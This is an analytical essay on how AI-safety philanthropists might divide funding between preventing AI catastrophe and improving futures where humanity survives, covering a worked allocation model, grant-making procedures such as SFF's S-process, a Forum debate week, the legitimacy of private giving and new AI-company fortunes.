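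Even a pause of a few years may be too short for some of these problems. Wei Dai, a long-time contributor to LessWrong, argues in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that at least one danger other than takeover will probably stay unsolved without a pause of several decades. He points out that protecting digital minds may require an understanding of consciousness, and that advanced AI may favour concentrated power whatever anyone does. If he is right, much of the work in the table will fail without a long pause, and a donor should put more into making one possible. Tools for checking treaty compliance would be a natural place to start, because governments are unlikely to pause unless they can see that their rivals have too.

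### How much could each area absorb?

Doubling better-futures funding would cost about $65 million a year. At Forethought's average cost per person, that would pay for about 200 more people. MacAskill writes in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that the supply of new people for many of these areas is "almost nonexistent", while AI safety has several established fellowships. He adds that technical safety researchers can start on about $1 million a year, including shares, at some employers, which is many times what Longview's digital-minds fellowships pay.

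The table estimates what each area could usefully spend in a year on new projects. The sizes come from funders' own plans where possible, but the numbers of projects are guesses.

| Area | What the money would buy | Cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizures of power | Two grants of about $450,000 in each of Longview's twelve areas | $10.7M | People |
| AI character | One evaluator the size of Forethought | $4.1M | People, and companies' cooperation |
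| Digital minds | Another programme as big as Longview's assumed $5M | $5.0M | People |
| Space | One think tank the size of Forethought | $4.1M | Knowing what to recommend |
| Reasoning and coordination | The top of Coefficient's planned range | $10.0M | Funds |
| **Total** | | **$33.9M** | |

On these figures, the five areas could absorb about half of the $65 million. Longview may already be funding part of the first row. A typical grant there could be much smaller or larger than $450,000, the geometric mean of Longview's range. At $2 million each, the same 24 grants would cost $48 million.

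Longview says of power concentration that "not enough people work on it directly", which is why it also offered to pay for retraining and time away from teaching. Early in 2026, Forethought's *Expression of interest (power concentration)* went further, offering money and practical help even to people with no relevant expertise or specific idea. These offers suggest that good projects are scarce, so for the next year or two a donor might achieve more by helping people enter the field than by offering larger grants to the few already in it.

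A lack of money limits work on tools more, since Coefficient had already invited proposals when it cut back. Other donors could ask to see the proposals it turned down. Good Ventures' withdrawal from some causes may have left similar funding gaps in those causes.

Funders could spend far more on computing power than on any of this. Forethought wants them to be ready to spend well over $100 million on running AI systems that do strategic research, which alone would more than double current funding for better futures. This would take few new staff, but they would have to tell good strategic advice from advice that merely sounds good. The money would be wasted if the systems couldn't yet give good advice.

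## How would a funder turn these arguments into a split of a budget?

A funder who thinks both kinds of work do good can split her budget by the standard economic rule, which is to move money to the area where the last dollar does more good until it does equal good in both. Returns usually fall as an area grows, because funders pay for the best projects first, so the two eventually match.

The value of the future is roughly the chance that we survive (S) times how good the future is if we do (F), so raising either by the same percentage does equal good. The funder should therefore shift money between the two until another million dollars would raise either one by the same percentage.

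### A worked example

To turn this rule into a split, she has to know how quickly returns fall. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for fields that contain many different problems, under which each doubling of spending produces the same amount of progress. For example, the rate of new drug approvals in the United States has stayed roughly steady while research spending has grown exponentially. He calls it a law only in the sense that Moore's law is one, and accepts that the drug figures may have other causes.

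Suppose that spending x on survival raises ln S by a·ln x, and that spending y on better futures raises ln F by b·ln y. Here a is roughly the percentage by which S rises when survival spending rises by 1%, and b is the same for F. Another dollar adds a/x to the logarithm of the future's value if it goes to survival, and b/y if it goes to better futures. The best split makes these gains equal, which happens when x/y = a/b, so survival should get a share a/(a + b) of the money and better futures b/(a + b).

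The table shows the best split for several invented values of a and b.

| Doubling survival spending moves S from 80% to | Doubling better-futures spending moves F from 10% to | a/b | Best split (survival/better futures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.3% | 10.14% | 0.25 | 20/80 |
| 81.1% | 10.14% | 1 | 50/50 |
| 81.1% | 10.035% | 4 | 80/20 |
| 81.1% | 10.007% | 19 | 95/5 |
| 81.1% | 10.001% | 99 | 99/1 |

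A 95/5 split is best only if survival responds 19 times as strongly as flourishing to the same percentage increase in spending. Better-futures work probably receives about 3.6% of AI safety money. If everything else counts as survival work, the current split is best only if survival responds about 27 times as strongly. The plausible range for that share is 2–6%, which gives a figure between 16 and 49 times.

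A moderately wrong split does fairly little harm. If 80/20 were best, a 95/5 split would lower the value of the future by about 0.35%, which is as bad as lowering the chance of survival by 0.3 percentage points. If 50/50 were best, a 95/5 split would be as bad as lowering the chance of survival by 2.6 points.

The guesses in Forethought's *Supplement* point to a very different split from the present one. MacAskill and Trammell think better-futures work is 10 to 100 times less tractable, meaning the same percentage increase in spending closes a tenth to a hundredth as much of the gap. But with S at 80% and F at 10%, the flourishing problem is 36 times as large. Multiplying the two ratios puts b between 0.36 and 3.6 times a, so better-futures work should get between 26% and 78% of the money. Neglect affects only how far current spending is from that target. MacAskill and Trammell don't propose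 a figure themselves and conclude only that a mixed portfolio is best.

At the same S and F, the present split would be best only if better-futures work were nearly 1,000 times less tractable than survival work. MacAskill and Trammell argue that problems that seem at all tractable usually differ by no more than a factor of about 100. That is a rule of thumb, and influencing the far future could easily be an exception. If S and F are both 50%, a 27-fold difference would be enough to justify the present split.

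A funder who is unsure of b can use its average. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that flourishing responds to spending as strongly as survival does, and a 90% chance that better-futures spending achieves nothing. The average b is then a tenth of a, so the best share for better futures is about 9%. That is more than double its current share, so she could favor expanding the work even though she thinks it will probably fail.

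### Where the example breaks down

The formula allows S to exceed 100%, which is impossible. With a at 0.02, as in most of the table, this hardly matters, because survival spending would have to grow about 70,000-fold to raise S from 80% to 100%. If a were 0.2, roughly tripling the money would eliminate all risk, according to the formula. A funder who believes that survival work is currently very effective should therefore expect its returns to fall faster than the formula implies.

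The formula also wrongly makes F zero if philanthropists spend nothing on it. Courts, journalists and voters already do a lot to prevent dictatorship without longtermist money, and AI companies spend their own money on safety. A more realistic version would add these efforts to x and y before comparing them. That could remove the case for funding a project that many people already support, even if b is high.

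Cotton-Barratt expects returns to be higher than logarithmic when a field is young and lower when it is nearly exhausted. He cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields and with the square root of the total in young ones. Quadrupling the number of contributors to a young field would therefore double the number of first-rate ones.

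Returns might even increase at first. A few researchers may achieve little until there are others to check their work and employ their students. Suppose the first $20 million spent on a field did almost nothing and the next $20 million made it productive. A funder who judged the field only by what the most recent spending achieved would stop just before it became productive. She should compare the whole $40 million programme with what else she could fund. A field can also receive more money than its people can use. By the earlier rough estimate, the main better-futures areas could absorb only about $34 million a year in new projects, apart from computing power, so returns might fall sharply beyond that.

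If a grant raises both S and F, the funder should add up the two percentage gains. Suppose S is 80% and F is 10%. One grant raises S by 0.001 percentage points and F by 0.0001 points, and another at the same price raises only S, by 0.0015 points. The first increases the value of the future by 0.00225% and the second by about 0.0019%, so the first is better, although someone comparing them only on survival would reject it.

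### Why small donors should often pick one side

The best split applies to all funders' money combined. A donor who thinks the field's funding should be split 80/20 and divides her own gift 80/20 is acting as if everyone else's money were already split that way.

Suppose a new funder has $100 million to add to the $1.8 billion that others are spending in 2026, of which about $65 million goes to better futures. If she thinks better futures should get 20% of the resulting $1.9 billion, the target is $380 million. She should give all her money to better futures, though that would bring the total there to only about $165 million. If she thinks the best share is 5%, the target is $95 million, so she should give $30 million to better futures and $70 million to survival. If she thinks it is 1%, better futures already gets too much, and she should give everything to survival. She should divide her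 money only if she thinks the best share for better futures is between 3.4% and 8.7%.

For a donor with $1 million, that range shrinks to between 3.61% and 3.66%, so she should almost always fund only one side. This is a version of an argument that the Effective Altruism Forum's article *Philanthropic diversification* traces to Landsburg in 1997. If your first dollar does the most good at one charity, your second probably does too, and so on until your money runs out. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, points out that this stops being true for large donors, because the best charity for the first dollar may no longer be the best after $100,000.

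Coefficient Giving is large enough to need a mixed portfolio. Suppose it spends $1 billion and other funders spend $800 million, of which about $55 million goes to better futures. If the target for all funders combined is 80% for survival and 20% for better futures, Coefficient would have to give about $695 million to survival and $305 million to better futures. Its own split would be roughly 70/30 because the other funders give less than 20% to better futures.

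Current totals leave out later spending, which also matters. *Despite billions of extra funding, small donors can still have a significant impact*, a post on the same forum, argues that longtermists should consider how much they expect people to spend on a problem over time. On this view, new money lowers returns only if it exceeds what they expected. A donor who expects people made rich by AI to fund better-futures work should count that money before concluding that the work is neglected. She should also consider how other funders will react. If Coefficient responds to her gift by giving less to the same organisation, she has in effect paid for whatever Coefficient funds instead.

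### When the disagreement is about values

Averaging works well enough for uncertainty about tractability, which is a question of fact, but it is harder to average over moral views. Suppose the funder with $100 million is 60% confident in an easygoing view, which most surviving futures would satisfy, and 40% confident in a fussy one, which few would. For simplicity, assume only survival work does good on the easygoing view, only better-futures work does good on the fussy view, and returns stay constant over the whole $100 million.

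If she maximises expected value and the two views have equal stakes, survival scores higher, by 60 to 40, and gets the whole budget. If a dollar does three times as much good on the fussy view as on the easygoing one, better futures scores higher, by 120 to 60, and gets the whole budget instead. The switch happens when the stakes on the fussy view are 1.5 times as high, so the allocation depends on which common scale she uses to compare the two views.

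Maximising expected value can favour opposite priorities depending on the unit of value, even when the uncertainty is the same. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) illustrated this in its *Update on Cause Prioritization* (2018). Suppose you are unsure whether chickens matter. If you fix the value of helping a human, helping a chicken is worth either at least 1% as much or nothing, and even a 10% chance of the first makes farm animals a huge priority. If you instead fix the value of helping a chicken, helping a human is worth either up to 100 times as much or astronomically more, and even a small chance of the second makes humans the priority. Maximising expected value can also let a very unlikely theory determine the decision. In an example from Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, starving villagers need to clear a forest, but a tiny chance that felling a tree is as wrong as killing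 many people could decide what to do.

### Dividing the budget among worldviews

Open Philanthropy's solution was worldview diversification, which means dividing money into buckets and spending each under a different set of moral and practical assumptions. The simplest version splits the money equally among worldviews. A better one starts from how plausible the funder finds each view, which would give survival $60 million and better futures $40 million in the example. Open Philanthropy would then give more to views with more at stake, though less than expected value alone would imply, and would also consider giving more to views that other philanthropists neglect.

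One reason to use buckets is to protect exceptional opportunities. Open Philanthropy imagined dividing $100 million between helping hens and helping people, using an estimate that cage-free campaigns did 2,500 times as much good per dollar as the best global health charities. The funder then finds a way to treat a rare disease for $1 million that would do 1,000 times as much good per dollar as the usual health grant. That is still less than half as good as helping hens, so a strict maximiser would turn it down, but Open Philanthropy thought there was a strong intuitive case for funding it.

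Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, its current statement of the policy, lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive view. None separates work on survival from work on better futures. Both would presumably compete for money within the global catastrophic risk worldview, so the policy does not guarantee better-futures work any share. The 2018 update expressed scepticism about attempts to improve humanity's long-term trajectory other than by preventing extinction, calling them "a much narrower target to hit".

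Coefficient gives no formula for setting the shares, and says smaller donors can reasonably focus on one area. Its main reason for diversifying is that some moral views may have no common scale on which to compare them. Even if they do, returns fall as money concentrates in one area. It rejects the idea that philanthropists should diversify to avoid ruin, as investors do, because a donor who funds one cause faces no risk comparable to bankruptcy and should aim for the most expected good.

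One objection to fixed buckets is that they waste money. *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023) argues that if negotiation sets the shares, the relative value a funder puts on different outcomes will depend on arbitrary things such as who negotiates harder. It suggests that funders would often do better to ask themselves directly how much they value each outcome. This objection is strong when the disagreement is mostly about facts. A funder who believes S times F is the right measure, and is unsure only about a and b, has no good reason to leave money in a bucket where it does less expected good.

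### Letting the views bargain

*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) examines a third method, which treats moral theories as if they were people negotiating over what to do. It uses a formula from the mathematician John Nash. For each option, the funder calculates how much each theory gains compared with what it would get if talks failed, raises that gain to the power of their confidence in the theory, and multiplies the results. The funder then chooses the option with the largest product. In the example, if each view gets nothing when talks fail and survival gets x million dollars, the product is x^0.6 × (100 − x)^0.4, which is largest when survival gets $60 million. The algebra is the same as in the S times F example, with confidence levels in place of a and b.

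The table shows how each method would divide $100 million. The equal split comes from *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification*, a Forum post that finds it the best choice for someone who wants to limit the damage in the worst case.

| Method | Survival | Better futures |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the view you find most plausible | $100M | $0 |
| Maximise expected value, equal stakes | $100M | $0 |
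| Maximise expected value, triple stakes on the fussy view | $0 | $100M |
| Give each view a bucket in proportion to confidence | $60M | $40M |
| Limit the worst-case loss | $50M | $50M |
| Nash bargaining | $60M | $40M |

Bargaining avoids comparing stakes between theories, but the result depends heavily on what happens if bargaining fails. If the funder would otherwise keep last year's 95/5 split, any change makes one side worse off, so she would stay at 95/5 forever. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also object that the formula treats a 60/40 split as no better than a lottery with a 60% chance of giving everything to survival, yet most people who want to split their money would not be happy to gamble it.

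The result of bargaining also depends on which decisions the funder considers together. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must choose between killing one person and letting two die, and between giving $1 million to homeless people and giving it to reduce extinction risk. She is evenly divided between utilitarianism, under which the donation matters far more, and common-sense morality, under which not killing matters far more. If she bargains over both choices at once, she kills nobody and gives to reduce extinction risk. If she takes them one at a time, she flips a coin for each. A funder could likewise get different answers depending on whether she sets her AI and biosecurity budgets together or separately. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that a version of maximising expected value is better than bargaining.

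Bargaining is still a useful idea for finding good trades. Michael Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022) explores a version in which you divide money among moral theories in proportion to your confidence in each, and representatives of the theories then make deals. Open Philanthropy suggested a deal in which longtermist buckets would get more money if the risk of civilisation's permanent collapse turned out to be high, and less if low. A similar deal would suit survival and better-futures work. Better-futures money does most of its good if humans stay in control, so its supporters could give up some of it while alignment looks hard, in return for more once alignment looks easier.

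Projects that serve both aims reduce the conflict further. Suppose that, on each view, spending the $100 million on audits for hidden loyalties in AI models would achieve 70% as much as the best use of the money. Nash bargaining would then put the whole budget into audits. Maximising expected value would do the same, unless the stakes were more than 3.5 times as high on the fussy view as on the easygoing one, or less than about two-thirds as high. The funder could leave the moral question open if there were enough good audits to fund.

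### What better information would be worth

Since the best split depends so much on tractability, the funder might pay someone to study it before committing the rest of her money. MacAskill and Trammell argue that when few people have worked on a problem, we should take seriously the chance that it is fairly tractable and spend at least enough to find out.

Suppose a funder has $100 million, and survival work does one unit of good per $1 million. Better-futures work has a 25% chance of doing three units per $1 million and otherwise does nothing. That averages 0.75 units, so without more information she should spend the whole budget on survival, for 100 units. If she could learn for certain from a $1 million study whether better-futures work is effective, she would expect about 148 units from the remaining $99 million.

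No study of the far future will be that reliable. If it gave the right answer 70% of the time in either case, she should still follow it, and she would expect about 111 units. So even a fairly unreliable study can be worth more than ten times its cost. But if it was right less than about 61% of the time, it would be worth nothing to her, and she would do better to spend the $1 million on survival.

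Research like this can be cheap. The Future of Life Institute once recommended a grant of $119,670 to Cotton-Barratt for *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*, a project to study which work would most reduce the risk from superintelligent AI. The grant was equal to about 0.12% of a $100 million budget. A similar grant today could pay for a count of reversed reforms or a test of forecasters, and either could show that b is much lower or higher than the funder assumed.

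She could also learn by making grants. Tomasik recommends that large donors try many new charities and see which work best. For work on improving futures, that might mean defining success in advance, funding several small groups for two years, and giving more only to those that succeed. The results would also help other funders.

A donor with $10,000 can't justify months of research, but she could enter a donor lottery, in which many people pool their money and one winner decides where it all goes. *Risk-neutral donors should plan to make bets at the margin at least as well as giga-donors in expectation* notes that such lotteries reduce the research needed per dollar donated. If 100 people each put in $10,000, each has a 1% chance of directing $1 million, and only the winner has to do the research.

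## How do funders decide, and how is the debate conducted?

In a donor lottery, one winner decides where all the money goes. Several people help allocate most AI safety money, and which of them chooses between funding survival and funding better futures depends on how each funder finds its grants.

### Four ways of choosing grants

Coefficient Giving's leaders choose causes, and its specialists then look for grants within them. About 70 of its staff work on AI safety, and they find most grants through their own research rather than applications. In 2025 they made 226 public grants, averaging about $1.8 million each. In a July 2026 discussion, published as Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* (2026), Berger said much of Coefficient's giving is "hits-based". The staff expect perhaps 1% of a portfolio to produce nearly all of its value, so they look for a few large successes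 instead of checking whether every project delivered the promised results.

Hits-based giving lets funders support better-futures projects even if they will probably fail. But someone whose job is to find alignment researchers has little reason to compare them with people who study digital minds. Senior staff could make that comparison when they divide the AI budget among teams, as could Tuna and Moskovitz when they decide what Good Ventures will fund. Nobody has to, though, because Coefficient's list of worldviews doesn't separate the two kinds of work.

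Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mainly advises wealthy donors. Its staff design a giving strategy for each client and recommend grants, and the client decides whether to fund them. A client who asks for help with AI safety may never consider work on better futures unless an adviser brings it up. Longview also runs funds, including one for frontier AI and one for digital minds. Staff choose the grants, but donors largely decide which cause to support when they pick a fund.

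An adviser's own views could therefore matter a great deal. Tyler John, who took part in the Forum's debate, was formerly Longview's head of research and now advises several philanthropists. According to Tremlett's notes on the participants, John's doctoral dissertation covered the case for moral trajectory change.

SFF uses the S-process, which works roughly as follows:

1. Organisations apply, and SFF appoints a panel of recommenders.
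2. For each application she studies, a recommender estimates how much good the first dollar would do and how quickly further dollars would do less.
3. The recommenders discuss their estimates and revise them.
4. The funder decides how much of the budget each recommender should control.
5. Software simulates the recommenders taking turns. On each turn, a recommender gives a small amount to whichever applicant she values most, taking into account what the others have already given.
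6. The funder reviews the totals and makes the grants.

Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, each have $300,000 to give away in grants of $100,000. The applicants are an alignment laboratory, a group that audits AI models for hidden loyalties, and an institute that studies digital minds. Ana scores a first grant at 10 for the laboratory, 7 for the auditor and 1 for the institute. Ben's scores are 2, 7 and 10. Each grant an applicant receives lowers the score of its next grant by 2 points for the laboratory or the auditor and by 4 for the institute, but never below zero.

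| Turn | Laboratory | Auditor | Institute | $100,000 goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 7 | 1 | Laboratory |
| Ben | 0 | 7 | 10 | Institute |
| Ana | 8 | 7 | 0 | Laboratory |
| Ben | 0 | 7 | 6 | Auditor |
| Ana | 6 | 5 | 0 | Laboratory |
| Ben | 0 | 5 | 6 | Institute |

The laboratory gets $300,000, the institute $200,000 and the auditor $100,000. Ana would have funded the auditor on her last turn if Ben had not already done so. A committee that averaged the opening scores would have ranked the auditor first with 7 points, followed by the laboratory with 6 and the institute with 5.5. The S-process instead lets Ben support digital minds even though Ana thinks the work is nearly worthless.

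If the funder trusted Ana more and gave her $500,000 and Ben $100,000, the institute would get $100,000 and the auditor $200,000, while the laboratory would still get $300,000. So Tallinn can shift money between survival and better futures by choosing different recommenders or changing their budgets, without stating a split. The recommenders also affect the split, less visibly, each time they score an application.

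The fourth procedure is to let anyone apply at any time. EA Funds is closing its Long-Term Future Fund, which has made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million since 2017, and replacing it with a Transformative AI Fund. The new fund will mostly make grants of less than $150,000 to people starting something. It expects many of its best grants to go to projects its staff would not have thought to request.

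Under this procedure, the fund can support better-futures work only if someone proposes it. Lowe Lundin, who runs the fund, and his small team then decide which proposals to accept. They will consider work on flourishing futures and digital sentience, but expect it to make up "a small minority of grants". The fund started with about $1 million. If better-futures work received 10% of that, it would get about $100,000, less than one grant at the top of the usual range.

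The fund plans to publish quarterly reports that break its grants down by cause. If those reports list flourishing futures separately, outsiders will be able to see how much the fund gives to that cause. No large AI safety funder appears to publish a comparable figure.

### When the largest donor withdraws

In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several areas, reportedly including some right-leaning think tanks, outreach to high-school students, the rationality community around the website LessWrong, and work on digital minds and other questions about what should happen after alignment succeeds. Better-futures work thus lost access to the largest source of AI safety money just before Forethought began to argue for expanding that work.

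A recommender in that year's SFF round guessed that organisations in these areas had access to only about a quarter of the philanthropic money for AI safety. He thought they faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times as high as other applicants did. With logarithmic returns, such a bar would leave a field with a third to two-thirds of the money it would otherwise get. SFF gave more than $19 million in that round, more than the $5–15 million it had planned, but still left some of the gaps unfilled.

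Longview and Macroscopic are now the main philanthropic funders that name digital minds or AI welfare as a priority. The Transformative AI Fund may add a little money. Neither Longview nor Macroscopic publishes what it spends on digital minds, so outsiders can't tell whether they have replaced the money Good Ventures might have given.

Coefficient's staff recommended Forethought to others, so the donors' own limits explain the withdrawal in that case. More generally, the withdrawal doesn't show that the staff thought the work was poor.

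Moskovitz now also gives through SFF and Lightcone Commons, whose parent organisation runs LessWrong. In both cases a panel of recommenders chooses the grants, so his money could reach areas that his own foundation has left. The panels will decide whether any of it supports work on digital minds.

### The Forum's debate week

The Effective Altruism Forum held its Existential Choices Debate Week from 17 to 23 March 2025. Users voted on whether, on the margin, it is better to reduce the chance of our extinction than to increase the value of futures where we survive. "On the margin" referred to the next talented person or funder with no preference of their own. Users voted by placing their pictures on a line from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and could change their votes during the week.

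Tremlett chose the topic because people on the Forum had begun to talk less about longtermism and more about existential risk. He thought that if they discussed only extinction, they would overlook projects whose sole purpose was to improve the future. On the first day he hosted a two-hour written discussion with five guests, none of them from a technical safety organisation: MacAskill, John, St Jules, Colbourn and Mogensen, who was then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute.

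Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025) collected the comments voters left with their votes. Most of those who favoured preventing extinction thought it more tractable. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, wrote that increasing the value of good futures was probably more important but much harder. Zach Stein-Perlman was optimistic about the best research on improving the future but expected most extra work of this kind to be confused. Robi Rahman argued that new technologies are more likely to cause extinction in their early years, so people should concentrate on surviving now and improve the future later. He acknowledged that superintelligence might settle humanity's values just as early.

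Ozzie Gooen worried about teaching other communities to think in zero-sum terms, in which utilitarians securing 5% more of the universe for their own aims leaves 5% less for other people. He thought much of this work should happen in private.

On the other side, Derek Shiller pointed out that ordinary people have reason to fear extinction, whereas few people are working out how to reach a worthwhile future. Another user objected that nearly every political movement tries to improve the future. Shiller replied that those movements mostly assume the world will carry on much as it has for the past 50 years, and that few people are planning for a world where AGI is commonplace.

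Many others voted against the statement because they expected terrible suffering in the future, for example if people treated digital minds as they now treat livestock. Matthew Dahlhausen said he would give extinction more weight if factory farming ended, people took serious steps to help wild animals, and global inequality fell sharply.

Others rejected the choice between the two aims. Peter Wildeford noted that much policy work addresses many threats at once, most of which would not cause extinction. Darren McKee thought promoting democracy would help both aims and that nobody could say which it would help more.

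The closing post, *Best of*, shows the final distribution of votes as a picture, without a count or an average. The Forum did publish figures after an earlier debate week on animal welfare and global health. The 564 votes averaged 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, and commenters averaged 0.72. If commenters in March 2025 were equally typical, their votes give some idea of the result. Of the 21 votes shown beside the thread's more highly rated comments, 15 were against the statement and six were in favour, and their average was about a third of the way from neutral to strong disagreement. That points towards improving futures, but the sample is small, and readers' upvotes helped to select it.

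Even an exact result would be little help in deciding how to divide money. Because Tremlett counted the survival of AI systems as the survival of intelligent life, most alignment research fell on the side of improving futures. Cotton-Barratt voted strongly against the statement, yet he thinks existential risk from AI deserves the most attention. William Kiely ignored the definition and voted fairly strongly in favour, but he and Cotton-Barratt might fund the same laboratory.

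MacAskill had warned of this problem in a post on the Forum's page for the event, *existential choices debate week*. He predicted that few people who understood the statement would agree with it, and suggested ranking four narrower activities instead. Colbourn wanted a survey of voters' background beliefs. He thinks extinction within five years is more than 50% likely without further intervention, and expected many opponents of the statement to switch sides if they came to share that estimate.

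An adviser to wealthy donors thought the Forum should not have held the debate. He argued that few projects fall clearly on one side of the question, that almost no philanthropist outside effective altruism thinks in these terms, and that debating it in public makes the community look out of touch. Tremlett answered that he had chosen the topic to make people on the Forum examine their assumptions, not to win over outsiders. He added that AI safety is a broad field, and that someone choosing a career or a grant within it might need a view on this distinction. The adviser's objection is strongest for projects that serve both aims and weaker for a donor who must choose between Longview's two funds.

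### Better Futures week, and whether any money moved

The Forum returned to the subject in April 2026, eight months after Forethought published its essays. Toby Tremlett highlighted all six for a week and invited questions for Moorhouse, who had co-written two of them. This time there was no vote and no panel of opponents. Readers still raised serious objections, including some about aiming for near-best futures and about when to pause AI, but there is no record from that week of how many people the essays had convinced. The March 2025 vote doesn't show this either, because it came before the essays.

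Apart from gifts to Forethought, no published grant appears to cite either event or the essays as its reason. The Transformative AI Fund comes closest, though the sums involved are tiny. EA Funds mentions discussions such as those in the Forum's debate weeks when explaining the fund's scope. The debates may have persuaded its staff to consider flourishing futures, or to keep such grants to a small minority.

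During the debate week, one participant also proposed software that would find a fair bargain among the members of a group and guide an AI system accordingly. He offered to help find funding for anyone who could build it, but no published grant appears to have followed.

More practical writing may lead to donations sooner. When the SFF recommender described the gaps left by Good Ventures and listed organisations that could use more money, one reader replied that the post had persuaded them to sell an extra $200,000 of OpenAI shares so they could donate sooner. This is one anecdote, but it suggests that advocates of better-futures work might raise more by publishing a list of projects and their costs than by winning another debate about priorities.

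### Who takes part, and what they stand to gain

Anyone with a Forum account could vote, and those who chose to may have been unusually interested in philosophy or animal welfare. A student's vote also counted as much as a grantmaker's. The result is therefore weak evidence of what the wider public wants or what funders think.

Funders mostly decide in private. Longview's clients don't have to explain why they accept or reject a recommendation, and Coefficient makes some grants it doesn't announce. There can be good reasons for this. EA Funds leaves a grant out of its public database if it agrees with the recipient that publicity would harm the work, though it still includes the grant in its totals. But when a foundation turns down a better-futures project, outsiders usually can't learn whether it doubted the argument, doubted the team or worried about its reputation, so critics of the decision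 have to guess which objection to answer.

Many of the people who argue publicly also need money from the donors they are trying to persuade. MacAskill and Moorhouse work at Forethought, which raises money on the basis of research like theirs. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Forum and EA Funds, and the announcement that mentions the debate weeks also includes a request for donations.

Safety organisations have the same conflict of interest, with more money at stake. Shlegeris called better-futures work much less tractable, and his organisation has since received one of Coefficient's largest grants. Greenblatt, who also works there, and co-authors from METR reported findings about the Hugging Face attack that strengthen the case for work like theirs. If financial interest distorts the debate in proportion to the sums involved, the distortion probably favours survival work.

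None of this shows that anyone is insincere. People often join an organisation because they already believe in its cause, and the researchers who know most about a risk usually work on it. A donor can still give extra weight to what people say against their own interests. Shlegeris conceded that improving good futures is probably the more important problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse have also made concessions about tractability and space governance. Together, these concessions suggest that the problem is large and that nobody yet knows how to make much progress on it.

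### Should private donors make this choice?

On 9 July 2026 Berger debated Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist and longtime critic of large-scale philanthropy. Asterisk, the magazine that hosted the debate, receives money from Coefficient, and Reich once sat on the board of GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Coefficient grew out of. Neither discussed how to divide funding between survival and better futures, but their disagreement bears on who may decide it.

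Reich argued that large-scale philanthropy is a form of power because it turns private wealth into public influence, and that in a democracy power deserves scrutiny rather than gratitude. He imagined Bill Gates watching a documentary about a foreign school curriculum while exercising and deciding to try it in American schools. Reich has ideas about education too, but he can't impose them on anyone. He also asked why the public should subsidise such choices through tax relief for donors.

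Reich thinks philanthropy can justify its role by funding long experiments that governments and markets won't attempt. If an experiment works, the donor should present it to the public and let a legislature decide whether to expand it, a process Reich called an "audition" for legitimacy.

Berger sees a billionaire's giving as broadly continuous with that of someone who donates a few hundred dollars, because both are trying to act on their own idea of a good world. He thinks requiring public justification for all giving would leave people too little freedom. He added that democracies neglect those who can't vote in them, such as children who need a malaria vaccine but have no representative in Congress, farm animals, and people who would move to a city if it had more housing.

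Reich accepted that his theory doesn't transfer easily to global giving, where there is no world government to approve it. He still thought lasting solutions need working states, which makes philanthropy a worthwhile second best. He was harsher about the very long run, saying that much of what people claim about events 300 years from now is guesswork.

Future people and digital minds fit Berger's argument even better than his own examples, since no one can represent them by ordinary means. However, they also can't tell a donor that she has misjudged their interests. A funder can find out whether a vaccine works and whether families want it, but it can't ask the future inhabitants of distant galaxies whether they like the rules it helped write for them.

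Coefficient's size within AI safety weakens Berger's comparison with small donors. It accounts for more than half of the field's expected funding in 2026, although Berger pointed out that it was about a tenth as large as the Gates Foundation in 2025 and doesn't expect it to dominate philanthropy. When Good Ventures decides not to fund an area, that decision affects which questions researchers can afford to study, which an individual's monthly donation would never do.

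Reich's test doesn't clearly favour either kind of work. Campaigns for limits on domestic surveillance and for off-switches in data centres both have to persuade legislators. Research on AI character and research on alignment can both change how millions of people's AI systems behave without any vote. The test is hardest for projects meant to have permanent effects, because later voters could not withdraw their approval. Yet MacAskill's case for better-futures work depends on some effects being permanent. His proposal for treaties that expire unless governments renew them would partly meet Reich's concern, as would work that keeps power dispersed while people decide what they want.

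Reich's practical advice, however, is to give large sums to organisations such as Coefficient that pool money from many donors. He has found that rich people in Silicon Valley want their giving to be effective, to finish within their lifetimes and to need few staff, but can usually have only two of the three, and he offers pooling as the solution. It would spare donors from building their own foundations, but it would leave even more of the choice between survival and better futures to a few unelected professional grantmakers.

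## Should funders spend before advanced AI arrives or hold money back?

Whoever directs the fortunes made from AI companies will have to decide when to spend the money as well as what to spend it on. Giving now can pay for work before AI systems become much more powerful. If funders invest the money instead, it may be worth many times more by then, but they could end up spending it too late to make a difference.

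### How large are the new fortunes?

In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe published an essay predicting a "third wave" of American philanthropy. According to The Next Web, she put the combined philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees at roughly $370 billion. If they gave away 10% of that each year, it would come to about $37 billion, which most commentators round to $40 billion. That is more than 20 times the $1.8 billion expected for AI safety in 2026, although much of it would go to other causes.

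In Asterisk's July debate, Berger called both of Ransohoff's inputs reasonable and put the total at perhaps $400 billion. But he stressed that this figure depends on the share prices of two volatile companies, and that nobody knows how quickly such a large surge in giving would begin.

Reich had more doubts about the 10%. He said even in earlier waves of new wealth, rich people tended to give away only about 1–1.5% a year. At that rate, $370 billion would produce $3.7–5.6 billion a year. Private foundations must pay out 5%, or $18.5 billion on the same sum.

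Reich also expects much of the money to sit in donor-advised funds. These accounts give donors an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for giving the money to charities, and the firms that run them earn fees on whatever stays invested. Berger was less worried because he believes the accounts pay out about 20% a year on average. A commentary in Fortune (2026) by the heads of two charities, GiveDirectly and Founders Pledge, puts the figure at about a quarter. Reich replied that, whatever the average, some accounts can pay out nothing for decades.

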